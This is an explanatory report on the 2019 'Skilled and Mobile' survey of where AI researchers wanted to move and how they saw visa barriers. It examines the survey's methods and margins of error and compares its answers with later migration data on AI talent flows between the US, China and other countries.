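# Where AI Researchers Want to Work: The "Skilled and Mobile" Survey and Immigration Policy

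## What did the survey ask, and whom?

*Skilled and Mobile*, by Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), is a survey of where artificial intelligence (AI) researchers would consider moving, what would decide their choice, and whether visa rules hinder research where they already live. Its seven authors worked at Georgetown, Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and Oxford. In autumn 2019 they wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), and 524 replied. They presented the results in May 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The answers matter to governments because training AI specialists at home takes years, and many governments would rather recruit abroad in the meantime.

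Before this survey, much of the evidence on the subject came from CVs. For the Global AI Talent Tracker, a dataset from the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, the compilers looked up where 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found a job (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown likewise worked out how many foreign graduates of US programmes stayed in the country. Such records are good evidence of where people moved but not of what they wanted, because a researcher who hoped to go to California and couldn't get a visa looks the same in them as one who never wished to leave Paris.

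The alternative is to survey researchers directly. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, surveyed 254 recent PhD graduates, but all of them had trained in the US. Zwetsloot and colleagues combined the two methods by using conference author lists as their sampling frame (the list from which a survey draws the people it contacts) and surveying people on it regardless of where they had trained.

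### Immigration policy around the survey

Several governments were openly competing for AI researchers by then. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite Canada's 2017 AI strategy, which made attracting and retaining researchers one of its four core objectives, and China's plan of the same year to lead the world in AI by 2030, which was accompanied by state and party programmes to recruit talent at home and abroad. France introduced special visas for technology workers and startup founders in 2016 and 2017. The UK announced a points-based immigration system in 2020 to attract more skilled workers. The US did not make entry easier for AI specialists, and in June 2020, during the pandemic, the Trump administration stopped issuing H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The respondents had already completed the survey by then, so the suspension can't explain their answers.

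Foreign researchers in the US tend to hold a series of permits, and Aiken and colleagues describe the main ones. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work for an American employer for up to three years on their student visa. After that, many need an H-1B visa. The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which officials judge by awards, patents, publications and similar evidence. Universities often use the J-1 visa for postdoctoral researchers. A green card grants permanent residence, and its holders can apply for citizenship after several years.

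The annual H-1B cap is the main constraint on most private employers hiring foreign workers. It allows 65,000 petitions plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees, according to HR Dive's *H-1B visa program hits 2027 cap*. Demand far exceeds that, so the government holds a lottery. For fiscal year 2026, only a third of candidates won a place, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *Navigating H-1B Cap*. Universities, the non-profits affiliated with them, and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt and can file at any time. This exemption matters for reading the survey because most respondents were academics, and a university could hire one of them without entering the lottery that Google would have to enter.

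The H-1B visa was much cheaper when respondents assessed it in 2019. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation raising the employer's fee to $100,000, and a federal judge in Boston struck it down the following summer, according to *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a $103,265 charge on petitions under the cap, which would spare universities (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). A month later the administration renewed the $100,000 entry fee that the court had blocked, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

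### How the survey ran

The team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card in a lottery, an average of $25 each for a survey that took a median of 17 minutes. The team pre-registered its analysis by filing a plan in a public repository, which leaves less room to search the data for a striking result.

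Immigration was a small part of the questionnaire, which mostly covered AI governance, forecasts of AI progress, research norms and employment. The broader scope probably made the sample less skewed, since a survey only about visas would have appealed most to people with visa experiences to report.

The immigration results appeared first in a January policy report, *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and again in the AIES paper that May. A companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covers the same people's views on trust, safety and military uses of AI. The forecasts appeared later, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022).

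These publications differ on one of the three groups the team contacted. They all list authors from NeurIPS 2018, and people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015 and had answered a 2016 survey that didn't ask about immigration. The policy report lists the third group as authors from ICML 2019, but the AIES paper, the companion paper and the forecasting paper give ICML 2018. The forecasting paper also gives the meeting's dates, 10 to 15 July 2018. So 2018 is right, and the policy report's error doesn't affect the results.

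The sources also differ on which group the 524 replies came from, and this discrepancy is harder to resolve. In the policy report, the AIES paper and the companion paper, the replies are out of all 3,030 people contacted, including the 2016 veterans. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues count 524 replies from the 2,652 conference authors alone, a rate of 20%, and another 84 from 352 veterans. Those two groups total 3,004 people, not 3,030. The true response rate is around 17% to 20%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

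The forecasting paper also reports that a technical error left some questions out of the survey for part of the sample. The team sent out a corrected version, which respondents completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. Zhang and colleagues do not name the missing questions where they describe the error, and both immigration publications give only the 2019 dates. It is safest to treat the immigration answers as 2019 answers, though there is a small chance that a few date from the first weeks of the pandemic.

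"Completed" is also a loose term here because, in the companion paper, Zhang and colleagues count anyone who finished at least some part of the survey. According to the policy report, 439 people were asked the question about moving.

### The three immigration questions

Respondents first saw a list of countries and marked those to which they had a greater than 25% likelihood of moving, for work or study, in the next three years. The options, in random order, were:

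- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Switzerland
- China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel
- "other", with a text box
- "none of these"

The survey's list of countries left out each respondent's own. Germany was missing from everyone's list, even though 22 respondents lived there, so anyone drawn to Germany had to type it in. This almost certainly undercounts interest in Germany, because people tick boxes more readily than they fill in blanks.

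The 25% threshold is low, and it doesn't separate possible moves from near-certain ones. A researcher with a signed contract in London and one who sees a 30% chance of moving there would tick the same box. Four ticks would imply a combined probability above 100%, unless the person expects to move more than once. Someone who gave each of four countries a 20% chance would choose "none of these", despite being more likely than not to leave.

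The next question asked which factors are important when considering a move to a country where the respondent does not already work or study full-time. Respondents could choose any number of these:

- good professional opportunities and environment, such as a job offer from an attractive organisation
- lifestyle and culture
- the political climate of the destination
- personal relations there, such as friends and family
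- ease of immigration to the destination, or incentives to move there
- current immigration difficulties in the country of residence
- "other", with a text box
- "none of the above"

The team took the six factors from earlier research on skilled migrants. These seem to have covered most of what mattered to respondents, since only 14 people wrote in something else, most often distance from family and friends. The format doesn't record how much each factor mattered, so a researcher whose decision depends entirely on a partner's job, but who would also like better food, ticks two boxes that count equally.

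The last question asked which problems, if any, are serious ones for conducting high-quality AI research in the country where the respondent works:

- too little government funding
- too little corporate funding
- too little funding for training students
- visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers or students
- no successful ecosystem for AI startups
- not enough top researchers and labs
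- a political climate not conducive to AI research
- "other", with a text box
- "there are no serious problems"

The question asks respondents to judge a country, not to report their own experience. An American citizen who has never filled in a visa form can tick the immigration box because a student or colleague got stuck abroad. A high score therefore measures how many researchers perceive a problem, and is weak evidence of how many have had it themselves.

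### Who answered

The respondents lived in 27 countries. The US had the most, with 209, followed by the UK with 54, France with 25, Canada, Germany and Switzerland with 22 each, and China with 21. The team could not establish a country of residence for 72 people.

The most common countries for a first degree were the US (115), China (84) and India (43); no other country had more than 23. Four times as many respondents had been undergraduates in China as lived there in 2019. A great many respondents had already emigrated at least once, which matters when interpreting their stated willingness to do so again.

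The respondents were fairly young, and the median respondent earned a first degree in 2011. Most were academics: 360 worked only in academia and 109 only in industry, while others worked in both or for governments and non-profits. Zhang and colleagues concede that drawing the sample from two conferences probably underrepresents industry researchers who build products and seldom publish, and may favour theory.

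To see whether the people who replied resembled those who didn't, the team gathered public information on a random 446 non-respondents. With other characteristics held constant, respondents had lower h-indexes (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each) and were more likely to work in academia. According to the forecasting paper, the average h-index was about 14 for respondents and 20 for non-respondents, and 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents. The gender balance was similar, with men making up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. Zwetsloot and colleagues see no "concerning levels of response bias" in these results.

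Answers to the question about moving probably overstate how mobile the field as a whole was. In the forecasting paper's comparison, 33% of respondents were still enrolled in a PhD, against 20% of non-respondents. The gap is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other characteristics, but the extra students are still in the sample. Unlike tenured professors, students about to graduate have to find a new position within three years.

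The comparison also can't show whether respondents and non-respondents held different opinions. In a note to the policy report, Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that researchers with unfavourable views of the US or the UK may have been less likely to answer a survey sent by universities in those countries. If so, the results would make both countries look more attractive than they were. The team had no data on non-respondents' attitudes, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

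### Citizenship and margins of error

The survey did not ask about citizenship, so "Skilled and Mobile" uses a common proxy, the country of a respondent's first degree, since most students take that degree at home. Respondents living outside that country are counted as non-citizens. By this measure, the sample had 108 non-citizens in the US, 26 in the UK, 17 in Switzerland and 15 in Canada, and too few in any other country to analyse.

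Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that the substitute misclassifies up to 20% of people. They expect it mostly to undercount Chinese and Indian citizens, because students from those countries go abroad for a bachelor's degree more often than others do and are then classed as American or British. Conversely, a researcher who took a first degree in Delhi and later became a US citizen still counts as a non-citizen, although visa rules no longer apply to them. Errors of this second kind would make immigration trouble among non-citizens look rarer than it was.

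The charts in both immigration publications carry 95% margins of error. The idea is that if the team could repeat the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the ranges drawn this way would contain the true figure for the whole population. For a simple percentage the margin is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who responded. It is widest when p is one half. In that case the margin is about 7 percentage points for the 209 US residents, 13 for the 54 in the UK and 21 for the 21 in China. A gap of ten points between France and Canada is therefore no evidence of anything.

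The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled. It doesn't account for bias in who replied, such as if graduating students were keener to respond or people who dislike America deleted the email. "Skilled and Mobile" also replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the overall average, which makes the answers look more alike than they were and the margins slightly too narrow. The margin is widest for the proxy non-citizens in Canada. With 15 people in that group, a result of 50% could plausibly mean a true figure anywhere from 25% to 75%.

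## Where did researchers want to go, and what stood in their way?

The United States was the favourite destination by a wide margin. Among respondents living elsewhere, 58% saw a greater than 25% likelihood of moving there within three years, Zwetsloot and colleagues report. The UK came next with 35%, followed by Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%), France (16%) and China (10%). Each share covers only non-resident respondents, meaning people who did not live in that country in autumn 2019. In the policy report, Zwetsloot and colleagues also give the number of people behind each percentage:

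| Country | Respondents living there | Non-residents who might move there | Share of non-residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 134 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 133 | 35% |
| Canada | 22 | 114 | 28% |
| Switzerland | 22 | 105 | 25% |
| France | 25 | 66 | 16% |
| China | 21 | 41 | 10% |
| Singapore | 3 | 34 | 8% |
| Japan | 7 | 26 | 6% |
| Australia | 5 | 25 | 6% |
| South Korea | 11 | 12 | 3% |
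| Israel | 4 | 9 | 2% |

Almost as many people ticked the UK (133) as the US (134). The US percentage is much higher because nearly half the sample already lived in the US and could not tick it. That left about 230 people who could tick the US, compared with about 385 who could tick the UK.

The ticks in the table add up to 699, or 1.6 for each of the 439 people who got the question. Each tick means a likelihood above 25% of moving to that country within three years, so the answers, taken literally, imply at least 175 moves. That is a lot even for a young group, so some respondents probably ticked countries they would merely consider.

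### Destinations by country of first degree

Zwetsloot and colleagues also grouped the answers by where people had taken their first degree: the US, China, India, the UK, Germany or elsewhere. A majority of every group selected the US, with shares ranging from 53% to 84%. The UK's share varied more, from 23% to 71%, and was especially high among people with British or German degrees. France and Switzerland also appealed most to people with European degrees, and least to those with American or Chinese ones.

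China drew 53% of those with a Chinese first degree and about 5% of everyone else, so most of its potential recruits would have been going home. The 5% may be too high, since a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American here. A country's scientific standing alone doesn't seem to attract researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of *Nature*, in which more than 60% expected China to be producing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

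The exact ranges deserve little weight because the groups are small. Only 23 respondents had a British first degree and 21 had a German one, and the US figures exclude anyone already living there, so those groups are even smaller. A group of 20 has a margin of error of up to 22 points. The Chinese result is more reliable, because 53% is far above 5% even with a margin of about 12 points.

### The claim that 78% found the US attractive

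The 58% leaves out the 209 respondents who already lived in the US. To include them, Zwetsloot and colleagues added them to the 134 who might arrive:

(209 + 134) / 439 = 343 / 439 ≈ 78%

"Skilled and Mobile" concludes that only 22% of the sample found the US unattractive or were unlikely to move there for some other reason. A note to its table puts the denominator at 434, but that would give 79%.

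This calculation treats living in the US as proof that a researcher finds it attractive. Only 108 of the 209 were proxy non-citizens. Most of the other 101 had probably grown up in the US, and staying in one's own country is weak evidence of finding it attractive.

Many residents were also open to leaving. Only 37% of them answered "none of these" to the question about moving. If all 209 answered, the number who might leave is

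209 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 132

which is nearly as many as the 134 who might arrive. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, and neither publication contains it. Counting only the 77 residents who named no other country, plus the 134, would cut the 78% to 48%.

The lower figure is too strict, since someone can love Boston and still see a 30% chance of taking a job in London. The figures of 132 and 134 are also not a forecast that departures and arrivals would cancel out. The same calculation for the UK gives about 46 possible departures and 133 possible arrivals, partly because someone who ticks four countries counts as a possible arrival in each of them but as only one possible departure.

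The US retained people well compared with other countries. The share answering "none of these" was 23% in Germany, 21% in France and between 14% and 17% in China, Switzerland, Canada and the UK. The American lead over the UK is too large to be chance, but the leads over Germany and France might be chance because the German and French figures each come from about two dozen people.

The team also asked researchers where they were likely to move, rather than where they wanted to. A researcher in Tehran who wanted to work at Stanford but expected a visa refusal had no reason to select the US. The 58% therefore partly reflects immigration barriers, and would probably have been higher without them.

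### Countries missing from the list

The survey's list of countries did not include India or Germany. Germany's absence is odd, because the team drew up the list from studies of where AI researchers worked. Canada and Japan were both on the list, and one of those studies, the 2019 talent report by the Canadian company Element AI, found that Germany, Canada and Japan each employed 4% of the researchers covered, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*.

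Aiken and colleagues did ask about Germany in their survey of US-trained PhDs, and 35% said they were somewhat likely to move there within three years. They asked only 37 people, some of whom answered about their whole career rather than the next three years, and "somewhat likely" is not the same as a 25% likelihood. The result still casts doubt on a ranking that puts France fifth and omits Germany. Zwetsloot and colleagues say their own results generally replicate that earlier survey, and they name Germany among its leading destinations.

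India's absence also matters because it may have affected the ranking, which covers only the countries the team listed. China's 10% came mostly from people with Chinese first degrees, 53% of whom ticked China. Nobody knows whether the 43 respondents with Indian first degrees would have ticked India at the same rate, but if they had, it would have drawn about 23 people, close to Japan and Australia.

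### Reasons for moving

When asked which factors were important in considering a move, 91% of respondents chose good professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the destination's political climate, and 60% personal relations there. Fewer chose ease of immigration or incentives to move (47%), and only 24% chose current immigration difficulties in the country where they lived.

Respondents ticked factors without rating their importance, so these percentages don't mean that jobs matter twice as much as ease of immigration. Visas also differ from the other factors because a researcher who needs one and can't get it can't move, even if it was the last thing they considered. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that future surveys use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random. For example, asking respondents to choose between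 a better lab with a slow visa and a weaker lab with a fast one would show how much they would give up for an easier move.

The tick-box format probably lowered the figures too. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes a Pew Research Center experiment on 4,581 American adults. Half ticked misfortunes on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no figures were 8 percentage points higher on average. For example, 63% answered yes when asked whether someone in their family had lost a job and struggled to find another, while 51% ticked that item on the list.

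The order of the misfortunes hardly changed, which suggests that the order of the reasons for moving may also be reliable. But the order did change in an earlier Pew experiment on personal traits. With yes-or-no questions, 78% described honour and duty as their core values, but with tick boxes only 44% did, and the item dropped from second place to fourth. Lau and Kennedy note that vague attitudes are more sensitive to the format than concrete events are, so the format may have affected the ranking of a vague reason like "lifestyle and culture".

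Researchers living in Asia were less likely to tick personal relations (36%, against around 64% in the US and Europe) and political climate (41%, against around 66%). Professional opportunities and lifestyle came first and second in every region. The Asian group had fewer than 50 people, spread over China, South Korea, Japan, India and Singapore, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Both gaps are too wide for that margin to explain. Researchers who have never emigrated may have fewer friends and relatives abroad, which could explain the gap in personal relations but not the one in political climate.

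The 24% figure for current immigration difficulties is hard to interpret because it includes citizens, who need no visa to stay where they are. Among proxy non-citizens, the share was 40% in the US, 31% in Canada, 21% in the UK and 14% in Switzerland. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the US and 23 for Canada, so it is unclear whether Canada was any better than the US. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge that low figures are also ambiguous, because some people may have had no difficulties while others may have had them but not let them affect their plans.

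The question was about moving in general, not to any particular country. Zwetsloot and colleagues still use the answers to attribute China's low appeal to a mix of professional, cultural and political concerns. They may well be right, but nobody asked respondents why they hadn't selected China. Language might matter just as much, and it wasn't one of the answer options.

### Visa problems as an obstacle to research

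Researchers in the US were by far the most likely to call visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research where they lived. Zwetsloot and colleagues put the share at 69% there, 44% in the UK and 29% in Canada. In Switzerland, China, Germany and France it was between 10% and 18%. If every resident answered, the approximate margins of error are:

| Country | Share seeing a serious problem | Margin |
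|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | ±6 points |
| United Kingdom | 44% | ±13 points |
| Canada | 29% | ±19 points |
| China | 16% | ±16 points |

The margin of error on a gap between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The gap between the US and the UK is 25 points, with a margin of about 15, so the difference is clear. The gap between the UK and Canada is only 15 points, with a margin of about 23, so the survey can't establish that British residents saw more of a problem than Canadian ones.

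The team's use of the overall average for missing answers also affects these comparisons, because it pulls countries towards the middle. If a fraction m of a country's answers is missing, then

reported share = (1 − m) × share among those who answered + m × overall average

The overall average on this question was about 50%, judging by the seven countries with the most respondents. If a tenth of the answers were missing in each country, a reported 69% in the US would mean that 71% of those who answered saw a problem, and a reported 16% in China would mean that 12% did. The gap would be 59 points instead of 53.

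The margins are too narrow because the filled-in answers are counted as real ones and all equal the average. In a textbook example from *Ad-hoc solutions*, the same method cut the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a set of ozone readings from 33 to 28.7. Neither immigration publication gives the number of missing answers by country, so readers can't correct for this, but the true American lead is probably slightly larger than reported.

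The 69% who saw a serious problem were judging the country as a whole, and had not necessarily had visa trouble themselves. They number about 144, but only 108 US residents were proxy non-citizens, so at least 36 of them were probably Americans thinking of colleagues or students. They could still be right, since a professor who has lost two students to visa delays knows something about the system. But several professors in one department may be thinking of the same two students.

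Readers also can't tell whether visas were the biggest problem that US residents saw, because Zwetsloot and colleagues publish results for only one of the seven listed obstacles, immigration. If 80% of US residents also called funding a problem, the 69% for immigration would look less striking.

A low figure does not necessarily mean that a country's visa system works well. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that residents may report few problems because employers there have little demand for foreign researchers, and so rarely have a visa refused. They add in "Skilled and Mobile" that this explanation would conflict with European governments' own view that they need more AI talent. It is more plausible for China, where few foreigners wanted to go.

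It works badly for Switzerland, where 17 of the 22 residents were proxy non-citizens and a quarter of non-residents said they might come. Many of those 17 were probably Europeans, who can usually take a job in Switzerland under its free-movement agreement with the EU. EU citizens don't need a visa to work in France or Germany either.

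## Did researchers move as they said they might?

The 25% threshold makes the survey's answers hard to check against what happened. Of the respondents living outside the US, 58% ticked it, so their chances of moving could have been anywhere from just over 25% to 100%, while the other 42% could have had any chance up to 25%. If they all judged their chances accurately, the share who moved to the US by autumn 2022 should lie between these limits:

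- lowest: 0.58 × 25% + 0.42 × 0% = 14.5%
- highest: 0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 25% = 68.5%

For the roughly 230 people who could tick the US, that means anywhere from 33 to 158 arrivals. Almost any plausible outcome would fit.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for departures. Of the 209 US residents, 37% answered "none of these" and 63% named at least one country, so at least 16% of the 209 (0.63 × 25%), or about 33 people, should have left within three years. The minimum number of arrivals is the same. There is no useful maximum, because someone who answered "none of these" could still have had a small chance of moving to each of several countries.

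The pandemic began six months into the three-year period. A researcher who correctly estimated in September 2019 that they had a 50% chance of moving had a much lower chance by April 2020, so if fewer respondents moved than expected, that wouldn't prove they had misjudged their chances.

### Plans and outcomes among US-trained PhDs

The CSET survey by Aiken and colleagues allows a rough comparison of plans with outcomes. They ran it from November 2019 to January 2020, just after "Skilled and Mobile" closed. They emailed 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at 20 top-ranked US programmes, mostly between 2014 and 2018, and 254 (11%) completed the survey. Of these, 93% recalled that when they enrolled, they had planned a career in the US, and 83% stayed to work there.

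The plans look fairly accurate, but this is a weak test. Respondents recalled their plans years later, and people tend to remember plans that match what they went on to do. Most respondents were also US citizens, who needed no visa to stay. Judging by the published totals, about 107 were not citizens, and 76 of those (about 71%) worked in the US.

Aiken and colleagues also asked for a percentage likelihood of moving abroad, which is more informative than a tick. The average was 24% for the next three years and 44% for the rest of the respondent's career. People working outside the US gave a three-year average of 42%, while most of those in the US put their chances at 20% or lower. With 160 answers from the US and 36 from elsewhere, the US average works out at

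(196 × 24% − 36 × 42%) / 160 ≈ 20%

The same calculation for the career question gives 39%, close to the 40% that Aiken and colleagues report, so the method seems sound.

An average of 20% implies that a fifth of these people would leave within three years, which is compatible with the 16% minimum from "Skilled and Mobile". Individual answers differ much more between the two surveys. In "Skilled and Mobile", 63% of US residents saw a greater than 25% chance of moving to at least one country, while most of the US-based PhDs put their chance of moving anywhere at 20% or less.

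The main reason is probably career stage. Everyone in the CSET survey had finished a PhD, and the US-based group had chosen to stay, since the 43 who left are counted elsewhere. A third of the respondents to "Skilled and Mobile" were still PhD students who had yet to make that choice. Citizenship matters too. Of the US-based PhDs, 64% were American citizens, while only about 48% of the US residents in "Skilled and Mobile" had an American first degree. The question format may also have had an effect. It is easy to tick Canada, the UK and Switzerland on a list, but giving a single likelihood of moving anywhere makes people consider how likely they are to stay.

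### How much immigration trouble mattered

Unlike "Skilled and Mobile", the CSET survey also asked about personal experience with immigration systems. Of 69 non-citizens working in the US, 60% reported significant difficulties with its system. Only three of the 24 non-citizens working elsewhere (12%) said the same of their host country. The margins of error are about 12 and 13 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be chance. This makes it more likely that the 69% of US residents who called visas a serious problem were describing real difficulties.

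Part of the gap may come from how long each group had spent in the immigration system. The non-citizens in the US had been there since at least their PhD, and 84% had held OPT at some point. Most of those working elsewhere had arrived recently, so they had had less time to encounter problems.

More than three quarters of the non-citizens who had difficulties in the US said these made them more likely to leave. Yet 74% of the 50 temporary residents planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship, so many people seem to have wanted to stay even though they found the immigration system hard to deal with.

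Of the 43 PhDs who had left the US, 60% said job opportunities abroad were extremely relevant to their decision, 57% said the same about family obligations, and 33% about the US immigration system. When asked to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned family and 23% mentioned immigration.

These figures probably understate how much immigration mattered to foreigners. The published totals imply that about a dozen of the 43 were American citizens. If none of the Americans chose immigration, about 14 of the 31 foreigners did, or 45%. The group is small, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 60%. The survey also doesn't cover people the US never admitted.

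### Chinese researchers who were already in the US

Records of later careers test this more directly. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors in the Global AI Talent Tracker. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at a US institution in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

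Over six years, 13% of the Chinese researchers left, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This is much lower than the survey answers would suggest. They implied that at least 16% of US residents would leave within three years, and at that rate about 29% (1 − 0.84²) would leave within six.

But the two groups differ. The 16% covers all US residents, including Americans and Europeans. Chinese PhD graduates of US universities have historically been unusually likely to stay, and Sheehan and Zhuang put their long-term stay rate at around 90%.

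A closer match is the survey's result for people with a Chinese first degree who lived outside China, 53% of whom ticked China. Taken literally, this means at least 0.53 × 25% ≈ 13% of them should have moved there within three years, or 10% to 16% allowing for sampling error. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 10% went to Chinese institutions in six years. Aiken and colleagues found even more openness to returning. Of 21 respondents born in China, 71% saw some likelihood of going back at some point in their career. Many Chinese researchers seem to have been open to returning but not to have done so.

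Border closures are one reason not to judge researchers' predictions about moving too harshly. In February 2020 the US barred foreigners who had been in China in the previous two weeks, and China restricted inbound travel a month later. Flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025.

The count of 87 also depends on where an employer has its headquarters, not where the researcher lives, so someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's lab in Beijing would still count as working for a US institution. The original 100 may include people who were already in Beijing in 2019. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

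### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

A country can keep nearly all of its AI researchers and still end up with a smaller share of the field if fewer new ones arrive. Sheehan and Zhuang report that US institutions employed or taught 59% of the sampled authors at NeurIPS 2019 but only 42% at NeurIPS 2022. China's share rose from 11% to 28%.

A newer edition of the tracker, published in September 2026 as the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, puts China ahead by 2025. It gives slightly different shares for 2022 (46% for the US and 27% for China), but the trend is the same with either set. The table uses the newer edition's figures for 2022 and 2025, and Sheehan and Zhuang's for 2019:

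| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last two rows give the share of all authors who had a Chinese first degree but worked outside China:

- 2019: 29% × 63% ≈ 18%
- 2022: 46% × 43% ≈ 20%
- 2025: 57% × 31% ≈ 18%

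That share hardly moved. China's gain came almost entirely from people who took their first degree in China and now work there, including some who studied abroad in between. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study with a similar finding. China now produces researchers who work on leading AI models and have never trained, worked or published abroad, although it also wins back some who spent years in America.

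The US share of NeurIPS authors fell by 25 points between 2019 and 2025, but the number at US institutions rose from roughly 3,250 to 8,700 because the conference grew, so the falling share doesn't amount to an exodus. The 2019 sample had 675 authors on 175 papers, which scales up to about 5,500 authors for all 1,428 papers. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. NeurIPS authorship is an imperfect measure of talent, since it leaves out researchers whose companies stop them publishing. If American companies have become more secretive than Chinese ones, the US share will look too low.

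The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net US gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", but the figure almost certainly covers more than one year's migration. It seems to compare where people work with where they took their first degree, so it reflects moves made over whole careers. Of the roughly 10,270 authors in the sample, 34% worked in the US and 13% had an American first degree. The difference of 21 percentage points comes to about 2,160 people, close to the reported gain.

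### The AI Index's 89% fall

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has dropped 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the claim in nearly the same words.

The 89% probably refers to net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals. Stanford HAI measures mobility by net flow in the chapter, and the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, puts the headline next to charts of net flow. The numbers also fit, since US net flow was 26.0 in 2025, and falls of 89% and 80% to that level would imply about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, both within the chart's range.

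The difference is important because net flow can collapse while arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 870 leave, for a net flow of 130. If arrivals fall to 948 and departures rise to 922, net flow falls to 26. That is an 80% drop, although arrivals fell by only about 5%. These arrivals and departures are invented, and the real drop in arrivals may be much larger, but readers can't tell its size from the headline.

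Starting from 2017 is also misleading, because net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and then fell 92% in three years. Researchers who answered the survey in 2019 described their plans for a period that ended with the US gaining far more AI talent than it lost.

The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI specialists through public career data. According to the appendix, Stanford HAI used Zeki's records of 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. This is a far broader group than NeurIPS authors. The records cover 21 countries, but not China.

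The chart shows a 12-month rolling average, which makes the size of the flows easy to misread. The values appear to be averages of monthly counts, because every country's 2025 value is a whole number of twelfths. If so, the US gained 26 people a month in 2025, or 312 over the year, down from about 3,900 a year at the peak. Both yearly totals are very small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors who live in the US.

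Adding up the other 20 countries in the same way gives a combined loss of 308 people, almost exactly the American gain. Zeki's flows therefore seem to cover little beyond moves among the 21 countries. A researcher who moves between Stanford and Tsinghua probably doesn't appear in them. The AI Index and the NeurIPS data measure largely separate things, so a fall in one doesn't confirm a fall in the other.

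Recent values are also less reliable than older ones. When a profile is out of date, Zeki assumes the person still lives in their last known country. This hides some recent arrivals and departures, which would tend to pull the latest net flow towards zero. The 2025 figure could rise as people update their profiles, though it is unlikely to approach the 2022 peak.

The UK, which ranked second among preferred destinations in the 2019 survey, had a net gain of about 62 people in 2025, the largest after the US. Canada, which ranked third, had a strong inflow around 2020 but lost about 85 people in 2025.

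### Other evidence on recent moves

Other data also suggest that the US has become less attractive, though for different groups of people. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, on technology workers in general. Moves across the Atlantic had slowed in both directions, but moves to the US fell so steeply that Europe made a very small net gain. These figures are better evidence of falling arrivals than the AI Index headline, because they show moves in each direction separately.

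The US seemed to fare better with the wider AI workforce, at least until mid-2025. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025), by the consultancy BCG, estimates a net inflow to the US of 32,000 AI workers over three years, including people who build and install AI systems. BCG expected new immigration policies and research cuts to harm the supply of top researchers more than the supply of this larger group.

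Studies agree less about retention. The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* reports that the US has kept a steadily smaller share of its top AI researchers since 2009, whereas the Carnegie Endowment puts American retention in 2025 at 89%, the highest of the countries it compares. Both could be right, since a high rate can still be falling. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 out of 100 doesn't settle the question, because they followed people who were already publishing at NeurIPS in 2019, and younger researchers may be leaving more often.

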